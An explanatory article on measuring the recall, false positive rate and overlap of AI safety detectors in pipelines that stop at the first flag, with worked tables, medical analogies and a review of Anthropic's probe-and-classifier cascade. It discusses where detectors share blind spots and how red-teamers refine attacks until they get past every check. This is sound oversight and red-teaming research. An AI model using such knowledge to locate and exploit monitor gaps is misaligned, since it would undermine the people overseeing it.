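# Estimating the error rates of safety classifiers when the pipeline stops at the first flag

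## What a pipeline that stops at the first flag records

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually run automatic safety checks, called detectors. A detector examines a user's request, a model's reply or an action that an agent is about to take, and either flags it as harmful or lets it pass. It may be a filter for forbidden patterns, a trained classifier, a probe (a small classifier applied to a language model's internal activations) or a second language model acting as a judge. Operators often run several detectors on the same traffic because each catches some things that the others miss.

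An operator who wants to drop a slow detector, loosen a threshold or pay for a better model needs to know how much each detector catches, how often it stops something harmless, and how often two detectors catch the same things. The log of live traffic is often missing some of the data needed to work this out, because many of these systems are halting pipelines. In a halting pipeline, the first flag decides the outcome and the software skips or cancels the remaining detectors, so the log doesn't show what they would have returned. These verdicts are not missing at random, because a detector's verdict is missing precisely when another detector has raised a flag.

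### Ten thousand requests

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Detector A checks every request, and detector B checks only those A doesn't flag. The table shows the verdicts the detectors would return if both checked every request, followed by what the service's log records.

| A | B, if it ran | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
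| flags | flags | 60 | 33 | A flagged, B blank |
| flags | passes | 20 | 66 | A flagged, B blank |
| passes | flags | 10 | 165 | A passed, B flagged |
| passes | passes | 10 | 9,636 | both passed |
| Total | | 100 | 9,900 | |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 1%. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of harmful items that a detector flags, 80% for A and 70% for B. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags, 99 of 9,900 for A (1%) and 198 of 9,900 for B (2%). Medical papers usually report specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate.

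Precision is the share of flagged requests that are truly harmful. It is 80 of 179 for A, about 45%, and 70 of 268 for B, about 26%. Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If only ten of the 10,000 requests were harmful and A's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, A's precision would drop to about 7%.

Overlap is the share of harmful items that both detectors flag, which is 60% here. The same measure for harmless items is 33 of 9,900, or a third of one percent. B's incremental recall is the share of all harmful items that A misses and B catches, which is 10%. B's recall is the sum of its overlap with A and its incremental recall. If the two detectors made their mistakes independently, they would both flag 56 of the harmful items (80% of 70%) and about two of the harmless ones, but they actually both flag 60 and 33. Even among items with the same true label, the detectors tend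 to be right or wrong on the same ones, which statisticians call conditional dependence.

These definitions assume that a verdict is a yes or a no, but real systems often have other verdicts. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own pipeline, CASCADE, which can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. In the version without a language-model reviewer, the false positive rate was 11.70% if a referral counted as a flag and 1.51% if only a block did. The detectors and data were the same in both cases, so an error rate can't be interpreted without knowing what counted as a flag.

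The log of the halting pipeline has only three kinds of entry. In 179 cases A flagged the request and B's verdict is blank. In 175 cases A passed the request and B flagged it. In the other 9,646 both passed it. The top two rows of the table have merged into one, and they cannot be recovered from the log. B would have caught 60 of the 80 harmful requests that A stopped, but the log would look the same if B would have caught all of them or none.

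### Halting as a product feature

Makers of guard software offer early stopping, and some recommend it. LLM Guard, a toolkit from Protect AI, runs its scanners in the order the operator configures. Protect AI's *API* documentation describes a setting that stops scanning after the first failed check. It is off by default, but the list of recommended practices begins with turning it on "to avoid unnecessary scans". Protect AI's *Best Practices* gives the same advice to improve response time.

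Traefik sells gateway software that sits between users and an AI service. According to Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, guards chained in sequence stop at the first block. If the guards run in parallel, the gateway cancels those still running as soon as one blocks the request or fails with an error. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes "tripwires" in its toolkit for building agents: when a check finds a violation, the program throws an error and halts. NVIDIA's guardrail library has an engine called IORails. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.guardrails.rails_manager*, IORails stops at the first failure when checks run in sequence and cancels the remaining checks when they run in parallel. IORails is an early release that operators have to choose, and NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* names a different engine as the default.

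Documentation of this sort shows what the products can do, but it is weaker evidence of how operators use them. Not every product stops at the first flag. For instance, LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* describes a gateway with a simple mode, which runs all guardrails in parallel and blocks the request if any of them fails, and a pipeline mode, in which a block ends the run. Some products can also return every verdict, as with the suppressed tripwires in OpenAI's *Tripwires*.

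The usual reasons for stopping at the first flag are speed and money. Guards that call an outside service add a delay to every request. Three guards that take 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds delay a harmless request by 600 milliseconds when chained, but by only 300 in parallel, because Traefik then waits only for the slowest. A language model used as a judge can be far slower. The local one in CASCADE took 2.5 seconds per call.

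Stopping at the first flag saves little detector computation. In the example, it avoids 179 of 10,000 runs of B, under 2%, and every harmless request that gets through still waits for both detectors. It saves more when the flag also keeps the main model from running. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer whose prompt is blocked pays for the guardrail check but not for the model's answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends finishing the check before the main agent starts when starting it would be too costly or too risky, and running the two side by side when a quick reply matters more.

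An escalation cascade saves much more compute by running a lightweight detector on every request and a more compute-intensive one only on the requests passed up to it. In an example from LiteLLM, a fast filter lets most requests through and sends those it flags to a stricter filter, which makes the final decision. If A and B worked this way, B would run on 179 requests instead of 9,821. B's results would then be missing for the requests A passed instead of those A flagged, so the log would show only how often B agrees with A's flags.

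### Missing verdicts and missing labels

So far, the table has shown whether each request is truly harmful. An operator doesn't have this information and has to use reference labels, which are the best available judgements of whether items are harmful and usually come from human reviewers. Reviewers cost money, and they usually see only what the pipeline has flagged. In CASCADE, they see only the requests that the pipeline refers to them.

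In the example, the two detectors together flag 354 requests, of which 90 are harmful, so a reviewer who reads the flagged requests finds a harmful one about one time in four. The 9,646 requests that both detectors passed include ten harmful ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 965 of them, on average, to find one.

The log is therefore missing verdicts from detectors the pipeline skipped and labels for items nobody reviewed. These two gaps are easy to confuse because both concern "what the detectors missed".

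Suppose first that reviewers labelled all 10,000 requests, but B's results were still missing for the requests A flagged. The operator would then know A's recall and false positive rate, the recall of the whole pipeline (90%) and B's incremental recall, but not B's own recall or its overlap with A. B catches 10 of the 20 harmful requests that reach it and would catch 70 if it saw all 100, but the operator could not infer the second figure from the first.

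Now suppose that B ran on every request, but that reviewers still read only the flagged ones. They could measure the precision of both detectors correctly and count the 60 harmful requests that both had caught. But they would not see the ten that both had missed, so they would not know the total number of harmful requests, which is the denominator of recall. Running more detectors on old traffic does not by itself produce labels, nor does hiring more reviewers supply B's missing verdicts.

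Medical statistics also distinguishes missing results of the test under study, called the index test, from missing results of the reference standard, the best available way of settling the diagnosis. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, reviewed 110 articles on the subject, 67 of which dealt with a missing or imperfect reference standard. They found that researchers regularly apply the methods for missing reference results but do not regularly apply those for missing index test results. A pipeline that stops at the first flag has both problems, and medicine offers less practical experience with missing verdicts, which correspond to missing index test results.

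In medicine, the error that this labelling gap causes in estimated accuracy is called verification bias, or work-up bias. It arises when a test's own result influences who gets a reference label. A biopsy is invasive, so doctors mostly perform it on patients whose first test was positive, and the disease that the test missed goes uncounted. Begg and Greenes described the problem in 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) connects it with what machine learning researchers call selective labels, outcomes that are known only for cases that an earlier decision picked out. If researchers leave out the patients without a confirmed diagnosis, they overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity, as Stahlmann and colleagues explain. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* cites a meta-analysis of a stool test for bowel cancer in which pooled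 sensitivity was 0.70 in studies with the bias and 0.36 in studies without it. Those studies covered different patients, so some of the difference may have other causes.

### Skipped, cancelled or never defined

An entry in B's column can be blank for several reasons, and an operator's options depend on the reason.

The simplest case is a sequential pipeline in which A flagged the request and the software never called B. An operator who has stored the request can run B on it later, but the result may differ from what B would have returned originally. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails periodically and automatically, so a late run may measure a newer model than the one in use when the request arrived. B also may not normally receive the original text. LiteLLM lets one step mask personal data and pass the masked version to the next, in which case the operator has to run B on the masked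 version.

When guards run in parallel, a verdict can be missing for a different reason. Guards A and B start together, and as soon as one flags the request, the gateway cancels the other if it is still running. Traefik leaves finished guards unaffected, so when A flags a request, B has a verdict only if it finished first. Anything that slows a guard down, such as a long prompt or a busy server, can therefore change which verdicts exist. A crash can too, because an error in one guard cancels the others.

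The requests on which both detectors finished therefore give a misleading estimate of how often both would flag the same request. If A's flag decided a request and B had already returned a verdict, that verdict must have been a pass, because a flag from B would have cancelled A. Apart from near-ties, the log contains no request that both detectors flagged, so an analyst who computed overlap from the completed pairs would get zero, whatever the true figure. As in the sequential case, the operator can still run the cancelled detector later, provided that the log records the cancellation. If the log records "not flagged" instead, the missing verdict will be mistaken for a pass.

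A verdict can also be missing because there was nothing to classify. Many services check the prompt with one detector and the model's reply with another. Amazon's service runs the second check only if the prompt passes the first, as does the Apache APISIX gateway when an operator sets it to scan both prompts and replies. If the first detector blocks the prompt, there is no reply for the output detector to judge. An operator could later send the blocked prompt to the model and check the reply. That would measure how the output detector performs on a service without the input detector, but it would not recover a verdict lost from the log. The distinction is slightly less clear when the input check and the model start together, as they do by default at OpenAI, because the model may have produced some text or used a tool before the check flags the prompt.

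Filling such a blank with a stand-in can seriously distort the estimated error rates. The test data for CASCADE contained requests but no replies, so the pipeline ran its output guard on an echo of each request. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş checked the individual records of the version without a language-model reviewer and found that this guard produced every block after the first 48 requests. It also produced all 23 blocks of harmless requests, which account for the entire 1.51% false positive rate.

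## Two guards in a row: how large the bias is

To find out how far a halting pipeline distorts error rates, we start with two equally good detectors, so that any difference between them in the log must come from the pipeline. The figures in this example are invented, and all the calculations below use them.

A service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Detectors A and B each have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. They tend to flag the same requests, so 72% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones are flagged by both.

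| A | B, if it ran | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | 720 | 4,995 | A flagged, B blank |
| flags | passes | 80 | 4,995 | A flagged, B blank |
| passes | flags | 80 | 4,995 | A passed, B flagged |
| passes | passes | 120 | 984,015 | both passed |
| Total | | 1,000 | 999,000 | |

A checks every request, and B checks only those that A passes. Suppose also that reviewers have labelled all million requests correctly. No service could afford that much labelling, but the assumption ensures that any error in the estimates comes from B's missing verdicts and not from missing labels.

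### Two equal detectors, as the log shows them

B runs on 989,210 requests, of which 200 are harmful, and it flags 80 of those 200. An analyst who divides 80 by 200 gets a recall of 40%, half the true figure. If the logging software records a skipped check as a pass, the analyst will divide by all 1,000 harmful requests and get 8%.

| | A, from the log | B, from the log | Either detector, if it checked everything |
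|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 40%, or 8% if skips count as passes | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Precision | 7.4% | 1.6% | 7.4% |
| Overlap among harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 72% |

No request in the log has two flags, so the measured overlap is zero. B's measured false positive rate is half its true value, which makes B look better than it is, but its measured precision makes it look much worse.

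The precision is low because A has already removed 80% of the harmful requests and only 1% of the harmless ones. About one in 5,000 of the requests that reach B is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of those that reach A. Precision would fall to 1.6% even if the two detectors made their mistakes independently, so it is a poor indicator of whether they share blind spots.

If the operator puts B first, the log shows a recall of 80% for B and 40% for A, although neither detector has changed. An operator who ranks detectors by logged recall will therefore prefer whichever one runs first. Users would see no difference, because the pipeline blocks the same 880 harmful and 14,985 harmless requests in either order. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that a rapid antigen test for COVID-19 followed by a laboratory PCR test has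 the same combined sensitivity and specificity as the reverse order. The order does affect the combined result if the first step alters what the second one reads, for instance by masking personal data.

No published study appears to have measured this bias in the logs of a guard pipeline that stops at the first flag, so the sizes given here are calculated. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) provides the nearest measurement, from the automatic checks on a deployed agent that builds interactive artefacts on request. The software skipped some checks on builds it classed as unsafe to probe, and recorded every skip as a pass. Over four runs, which may share some builds, this happened to 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones. As Xu points out, a check skipped on 16% of broken builds can't be credited with catching more than 84% of them, however good it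 is.

Those skips came from a safety rule rather than another detector's flag, but the same arithmetic gives a far lower ceiling on measured recall in a pipeline that stops at the first flag. A's flags keep B from running on 80% of the harmful requests, so if skips count as passes, even a perfect B would show a recall of 20%.

### Where the error comes from

Write *a* for A's recall, *b* for B's recall and *j* for their overlap, all as shares of the harmful requests. A passes a share 1 − *a* of the harmful requests on to B, and B catches a share *b* − *j*. Therefore:

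B's recall on what it checked = (*b* − *j*) / (1 − *a*)

In the example this is (0.80 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.80), or 40%. If the two detectors are independent among harmful requests, *j* equals *a* × *b* and the expression reduces to *b*. The log gives B's true recall only in that case.

The size of the error is easier to see with the covariance, *c* = *j* − *ab*, which is how far the overlap exceeds what independence would produce:

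B's recall on what it checked = *b* − *c* / (1 − *a*)

Here the covariance *c* is 0.72 − 0.64 = 0.08. The error is much larger, at 40 percentage points, because dividing *c* by A's miss rate of 0.20 multiplies it by five.

The error arises because the harmful requests A misses aren't typical. If they are hard for A because they are subtle or oddly worded, they will often be hard for B too. B catches 90% of the harmful requests that A flags (720 of 800) but only 40% of those A passes, and the log contains only the second group. If the detectors had complementary strengths, *c* would be negative and the log would overstate B's catch rate.

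The same formula works for harmless requests, with false positive rates in place of recalls. The covariance is then 0.0049 and the divisor is 0.99. The error is only about half a percentage point, but it makes B's false positive rate appear to be half its true value.

A similar halving occurs in medical data. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, analysed 1,309 people with symptoms who had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 111 (8.5%) tested positive the second time. If doctors had repeated the test only after a negative result, they would have retested 1,170 of these people and found 48 positives (4.1%).

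The next table keeps the recall of both detectors at 80% and changes only the overlap, which is the share of harmful requests that both detectors catch. The overlap can't be lower than the sum of the two recalls minus one, here 60%. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, takes this rule from the statistician Margaret Pepe. The overlap also can't exceed the smaller of the two recalls, here 80%. The correlation in the second column is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

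| Overlap among harmful requests | Correlation | B's recall on what it checked | Recall of the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 64% (independent) | 0 | 80% | 96% |
| 68% | 0.25 | 60% | 92% |
| 72% (the example) | 0.50 | 40% | 88% |
| 76% | 0.75 | 20% | 84% |
| 80% | 1 | 0% | 80% |

B's true recall is 80% in every row, but its logged recall can be anything from 0% to 100%. The example's correlation of 0.5 is realistic for two similar detectors. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found correlations between 0.15 and 0.60 for pairs of language-model judges.

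Yang ran every detector on every test case, so we can see what a pipeline that stops at the first flag would have hidden. The cases include 560 actions by AI agents that a guard should block. Two of the judges, both Claude models, missed 59 actions each, including 29 that both missed. If the second judge had checked only what the first one passed, it would have received 59 harmful actions and caught 30, a recall of 51%, compared with 89% on all 560.

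The result is very different when the first detector is a set of 174 text-matching rules. The rules missed 75 of the actions, and the same judge caught 68 of those, or 91%. The judge's logged recall on the same set of cases would therefore have been 51% or 91%, depending on which detector came before it. The cases were written as tests, not taken from live traffic, and the counts treat a referral to a human as a catch. For some batches, the provider also served a different version of the second judge than Yang had requested. These details are unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the exact percentages would differ in other settings.

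### What the log leaves open

An operator can't detect dependence from the log and correct for it, because *j* affects only the requests on which B didn't run. An operator who assumes independence will conclude that B has a recall of 40% and an overlap with A of 32%. That conclusion fits the log perfectly, but so does the truth, which is that B has a recall of 80% and misses most of the harmful requests that A misses.

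Without any assumption about dependence, the log still sets limits. B's incremental recall is known to be 8%, so:

*b* = 0.08 + *j*

The overlap could be from zero, if B would have missed everything A caught, to 80%, if B would have caught all of it. B's recall is therefore between 8% and 88%. By the same reasoning, its false positive rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%.

These ranges don't shrink as traffic grows, because the uncertainty comes from missing verdicts and not from a small sample. Their width equals A's recall or false positive rate, so the higher A's recall, the less we can learn from the log about B's recall. The range for a third detector placed behind A and B would be even wider, at 88 percentage points.

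Outside information about B would narrow the range. If the operator knew that B catches 80% of harmful requests in this traffic, subtracting the 8% in the log would give the overlap exactly. A vendor's benchmark score can be used this way only if the benchmark resembles the traffic, so a random audit of live requests is more dependable.

### Multiplying separately measured miss rates

Operators can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose they test A and B separately, correctly find that each misses 20% of harmful requests, and multiply the two rates. They will expect the pair to miss 4%, for a pipeline recall of 96%. In fact the pair misses 12%, so 120 harmful requests get through instead of 40.

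The missing term is again the covariance:

Joint miss rate = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *c*

The formula gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses the same formula to combine a blood test and a faecal test for a sheep disease.

Yang measured this error directly. Each of the two Claude judges missed 10.5% of the harmful actions, so multiplying their miss rates predicts that 1.1% would get past both. The measured figure was 5.2%, nearly five times as high. For the rules and one of the judges, multiplication predicted 1.4% and the measured figure was 1.3%. Yang found no dependence between rules and judges, but the study's planned tests were not precise enough to establish independence.

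In the bowel cancer data, a single stool test found nine of ten cancers. Two independent tests would together find 99.0%. Fanshawe and colleagues calculated that this would drop to 96.8% with a correlation of 0.25, 94.5% with 0.5 and 92.2% with 0.75. The second test actually found no additional cancers, so the pair stayed at 90%. With only ten cancers, this is weak evidence about the size of the effect, and the 95% confidence interval for the 90% figure runs from 60% to 98%.

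For harmless items, multiplication overestimates the false alarm rate. It predicts that A and B together will flag 1.99% of harmless requests, but they flag only 1.5% because many of their false alarms fall on the same requests. The stool tests provide firmer evidence here, since 1,299 of the patients had no cancer. If the tests' false alarms were independent, 18.9% of these patients would have had at least one, but only 13.6% did. Multiplying separately measured rates therefore overestimates both how much a pair of similar detectors catches and how many false alarms it raises.

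B's logged recall of 40% is the right number for calculating the share of harmful requests that both guards miss. A misses 20% of the harmful requests and B misses 60% of those, so together they miss 20% × 60% = 12%. But the 40% describes B's performance behind A, so it is a mistake to treat it as B's recall on all traffic or to compare it with a recall measured on all traffic.

### What the log gets right, and what missing labels do to it

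With complete labels, the log still gives the correct rates for A alone and for the whole pipeline, which has a recall of 88%, a false positive rate of 1.5% and a precision of 5.5%. It also correctly shows how much B adds by flagging requests that A passed: 8% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Without labels, an operator has only the share of requests each detector blocks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) states that such figures are "not themselves estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates".

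The operator cannot calculate A's incremental recall from the log. This is the additional share of harmful requests that would get through if the operator removed A and kept B. A caught 800 harmful requests, but B would have caught 720 of them, so A's incremental recall is 8%, the same as B's. Based on the log alone, it could be anywhere from zero to 80%. When a pipeline stops at the first flag, the operator can calculate incremental recall only for the last detector.

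Real services have incomplete labels, which can hide the bias. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, modelled a medical version of the problem, based on a trial in which women had an MRI scan after a negative mammogram. In their model, mammography finds 69% of cancers, MRI finds 86%, and the two together miss 9%. If the tests were independent, they would together miss about 4%.

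If every cancer eventually came to light, MRI would appear to find 71% of the cancers it had a chance to find, well below its true 86%, because the two tests tend to miss the same cancers. Ringham and colleagues assume, more realistically, that only a tenth of the cancers missed by both tests come to light during the study. Researchers then count the women with the remaining missed cancers as healthy, which raises MRI's apparent sensitivity to 96%, above the true figure.

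Their design differs from a halting pipeline in that a woman whose mammogram raised a false alarm still had the MRI scan after a negative biopsy, so no healthy women missed the second test. In a halting pipeline, A's false alarms never reach B, so the estimate of B's false positive rate is also wrong.

The same thing can happen in the constructed example. If reviewers read only flagged requests and treat the rest as harmless, B appears to have caught all 80 harmful requests that reached it, and its estimated recall is 100%. If they also find 20 of the 120 harmful requests that both detectors passed, the estimate drops to 80 of 100, or 80%, which equals B's true recall only by coincidence. If they find all 120, it falls to 40%. Better labelling could therefore move B's estimated recall away from the truth.

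### Decisions that go wrong

An operator may want to retire one of the two detectors to save money. If the choice is whether to keep B behind A, the log contains the data needed to decide. Removing B lets through 80 more harmful requests, avoids flagging 4,995 harmless ones and saves nearly a million runs. The operator can reasonably decide to remove B.

The log is badly misleading for deciding which of the two guards to keep. Removing A would let through only 80 more harmful requests, the same as removing B, because B would catch 720 of the 800 that A caught. Removing A looks reckless because the log shows it making 800 of the pipeline's 880 catches. If A costs ten times as much to run as B, an operator who trusts the log will keep A, even though B alone would catch just as many harmful requests for a tenth of the cost.

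The result of testing a detector by switching it off depends on what happens to the traffic it used to handle. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, ran this test on BARBICAN, a gateway from their own group that sends borderline requests to a small classifier and blocks whatever remains unresolved. Over 25,000 prompts, switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how they defined "off". They then left the classifier in place and fixed its answer to a constant, which showed that its verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier made little difference, because the rules around it gave its verdicts little influence.

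Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also surveyed 19 layered defences and found none for which anyone had reported the mix of harmful and harmless traffic reaching a later stage. Without knowing that mix, nobody can tell whether a precision of 1.6% reflects a weak detector or a strong one working on traffic that another detector has already filtered.

Getting the order wrong does less harm, because stopping at the first flag skips so few runs of the second detector. The greater risk is that the operator sees A's logged recall drop from 80% to 40% after the swap, mistakes this for a serious failure, and undoes a harmless change.

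Changing a threshold is riskier. B appears to catch few harmful requests and raise few false alarms, as a detector does when its threshold is too strict. An operator who loosens the threshold for that reason may be correcting a fault that doesn't exist. The change might still be worthwhile behind A, but the same settings would produce many more false alarms where B works alone.

The log is also a poor guide to the effects of changing A. Suppose users complain about false alarms, so the operator makes A flag fewer requests. A now passes 100 harmful and 4,995 harmless requests to B that it used to block. Based on B's logged rates, the operator expects B to catch 40 of the harmful requests and flag about 25 of the harmless ones. By this estimate, the change would let through 60 more harmful requests and remove about 4,970 false alarms.

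If the released requests resemble the rest of what A used to flag, B will catch 90 of the harmful ones and flag about half of the harmless ones. Only ten more harmful requests will then get through, but false alarms will fall by only about 2,500. The operator has overestimated the danger sixfold and the benefit twofold. The requests A releases first are the ones it flagged with the least confidence, and B may make more errors on those than on average, so the true result probably lies between the operator's estimate and this one. The operator can't tell where from the old log, because B never ran on any of these requests.

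Improving one detector can also make another look worse. Suppose an update lets A catch 100 of the 200 harmful requests it used to miss, including 60 that B had been catching. The pipeline's recall rises from 88% to 92%. B now receives 100 harmful requests and catches 20, so its logged recall falls from 40% to 20% even though B hasn't changed. An operator who monitors each detector separately would get an alert about B, despite the improvement in the pipeline as a whole.

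A detector can also improve on its own without improving the pipeline. Yang added a pack of cloud-security rules to the rule layer, which cut that layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. When combined with any three of the four judges, the improved rule layer gave a pipeline that caught exactly the same harmful actions as before, because the judges already stopped everything the new rules caught. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions but still caught two or three that each group of three judges had let through. An operator choosing a new detector therefore needs to test it on the harmful requests that the existing ones miss.

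## Anthropic's and Google's cascades: what was measured and what the logs omit

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Google each described a safety cascade that starts with a probe. Each cascade sends only a small share of items to a second detector that uses more compute, so most of the missing verdicts are for traffic that the probe passed. Both teams also ran their detectors on the same test data, which gives some idea of what is missing from live logs.

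### Anthropic's probe and classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of Sonnet's internal activations during the conversation. Sonnet produces those activations anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange (the user's messages and the reply so far) to a second detector, a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic over a month.

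The classifier doesn't overrule the probe. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, or log-odds. A logit of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm and a logit of 2 to about 88%. Suppose the system blocks an exchange whenever the final score is above zero. If the probe scores the exchange at 2, it passes only if the classifier's score is below −2.4, a probability of about 8%. If the probe scores it at 0.5, it passes if the classifier's score is below −0.6, or about 35%.

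The same classifier score can therefore lead to a block or a pass, so the final decision doesn't show what the classifier would have decided by itself. To estimate the classifier's own error rates, an operator has to store its raw scores and choose a threshold.

The system can also stop partway through a reply, because it checks the text as Sonnet writes it and a single flag blocks the rest. A reviewer who later labels a blocked exchange therefore sees an unfinished reply, which may not yet contain anything harmful.

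### What a flag rate of 0.05% shows

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, meaning that it processed real traffic without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Flags come from two sources:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

False positives can't outnumber flags, so the flag rate puts a rough ceiling on the false positive rate. If almost all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. Even if 1% of the traffic were harmful, the ceiling would be only 0.0505%.

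The flag rate puts no such limit on recall. A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million queries. If 100 of the million are harmful, the system may have caught all of them and raised 400 false alarms, or caught none and raised 500. Knowing the prevalence would sometimes help. In the constructed example, where 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, recall could be at most 50% with 500 flags. But an operator who hasn't labelled any of the passed traffic doesn't know the prevalence either.

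This makes it hard to compare systems by their flag rates. Anthropic's previous cascade, which used two fine-tuned classifiers and no probe, refused 0.036% of production traffic. The new one refuses 0.050%. The extra refusals could be harmful requests that the old cascade missed, or false alarms. The two systems also ran at different times, so the traffic may have changed.

The ceiling applies only to the cascade as a whole. Since the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic and the cascade flags 0.05%, fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ends in a flag. This is by design, because a needless escalation uses some computing time but doesn't refuse anyone. However, the classifier's verdicts are available only for the escalated exchanges, which are not typical of traffic. We don't know how many of the other 94.5% it would have flagged, correctly or not. A shadow deployment is a convenient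 time to find out, because no user is waiting for a response, but the published figures cover only what the cascade itself did.

### Testing the detectors on attacks

Cunningham and colleagues couldn't measure recall on live traffic, so they measured robustness to attacks. They collected about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers (people hired or invited to test a system by attacking it) tried to get dangerous information. They used only red-teamers whose exchanges had never been used as training data. A language model graded how harmful each reply was. To make the detectors comparable, they set each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

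Every detector scored every exchange, so no verdicts were missing. On this set, the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier were less correlated than the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers. Averaging the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two fine-tuned classifiers, although the researchers tuned each pair's weights on the same exchanges they used for the comparison. All three detectors learned from similar data, so the difference is probably because the probe reads the guarded model's activations while the classifiers read text.

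Yang's results for language-model judges and text-matching rules suggest the same thing. It seems reasonable to expect that detectors of different kinds share fewer blind spots than detectors of the same kind, but two studies aren't enough to establish how large the benefit is.

Cunningham and colleagues report Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two detectors order the exchanges from least to most suspicious. An operator would need a different measure to calculate overlap, because two detectors can produce similar orders and still miss different exchanges once each has a threshold. And if the set contains failed attacks as well as successful ones, two accurate detectors will be correlated because both are right, even without any conditional dependence. A smaller mismatch is that the probe in this test read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the deployed one reads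 those of Sonnet 4.5.

Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system and made about 198,000 attempts. Anthropic counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers found one, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts, or 0.019 per thousand, in Anthropic's version of its previous-generation system.

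The result is encouraging, but one discovery is too few to establish a fourfold improvement. If the new system were as vulnerable as the old one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but they aren't, because red-teamers learn from their failures. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the rewards between the two campaigns.

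The discovery rate also can't be converted into recall, because an attack that gets three of the eight answers past the detectors doesn't count as a high-risk vulnerability, even though each of those answers is a harmful item that the detectors missed. The denominator includes only attempts by users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, a filter Anthropic used to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. The detectors' own output therefore influences which attempts enter the statistics, much as in verification bias.

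### Does overlap on red-team data carry over to ordinary traffic?

Even if an operator had the full set of verdicts on the 7,000 exchanges and calculated the overlap exactly, that figure might not apply to live traffic, because the dependence between two detectors varies with the mix of items they check.

Suppose that two-thirds of the harmful requests in the constructed example are plain, and that detectors A and B each catch all of them. The other third are disguised, and each detector catches 40% of these, independently of the other. Each detector then has a recall of 80% over all the harmful requests, and 72% are flagged by both, as in the original example with its correlation of 0.5.

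Suppose the operator tests A and B on a red-team set of only disguised requests. Each detector flags 40% of the requests and both flag the same 16%, so their correlation is zero. The operator would conclude that the detectors are independent, which is true for disguised requests but badly wrong for the traffic as a whole.

B catches 40% of the harmful requests that A misses, both on the red-team set and in the traffic, because A misses only disguised requests. Red-team data may therefore be more useful for estimating how much a second detector adds to the first than for estimating how much the two overlap. The estimate of what the second detector adds is reliable only if disguised requests in real traffic resemble those that red-teamers write.

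Red-team data can also make detectors' misses seem to overlap more than they do in ordinary use. Red-teamers usually see whether an attempt worked and keep changing it until it gets past the whole system, so the attacks they develop furthest are the ones every detector misses. Most people who send harmful requests to a chatbot presumably put in much less effort, so their requests may be less likely to get past every detector.

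The same process could have influenced Anthropic's comparison. If red-teamers produced the 7,000 exchanges while attacking systems guarded by fine-tuned classifiers, they would have favoured attacks that fool such classifiers. The two classifiers would then make similar mistakes on those exchanges, while the probe would look like an independent check because nobody had been trying to fool it. It might become less independent once attackers had practised against it. The 1,736 hours of red-teaming are more relevant because participants attacked the probe and the classifier together.

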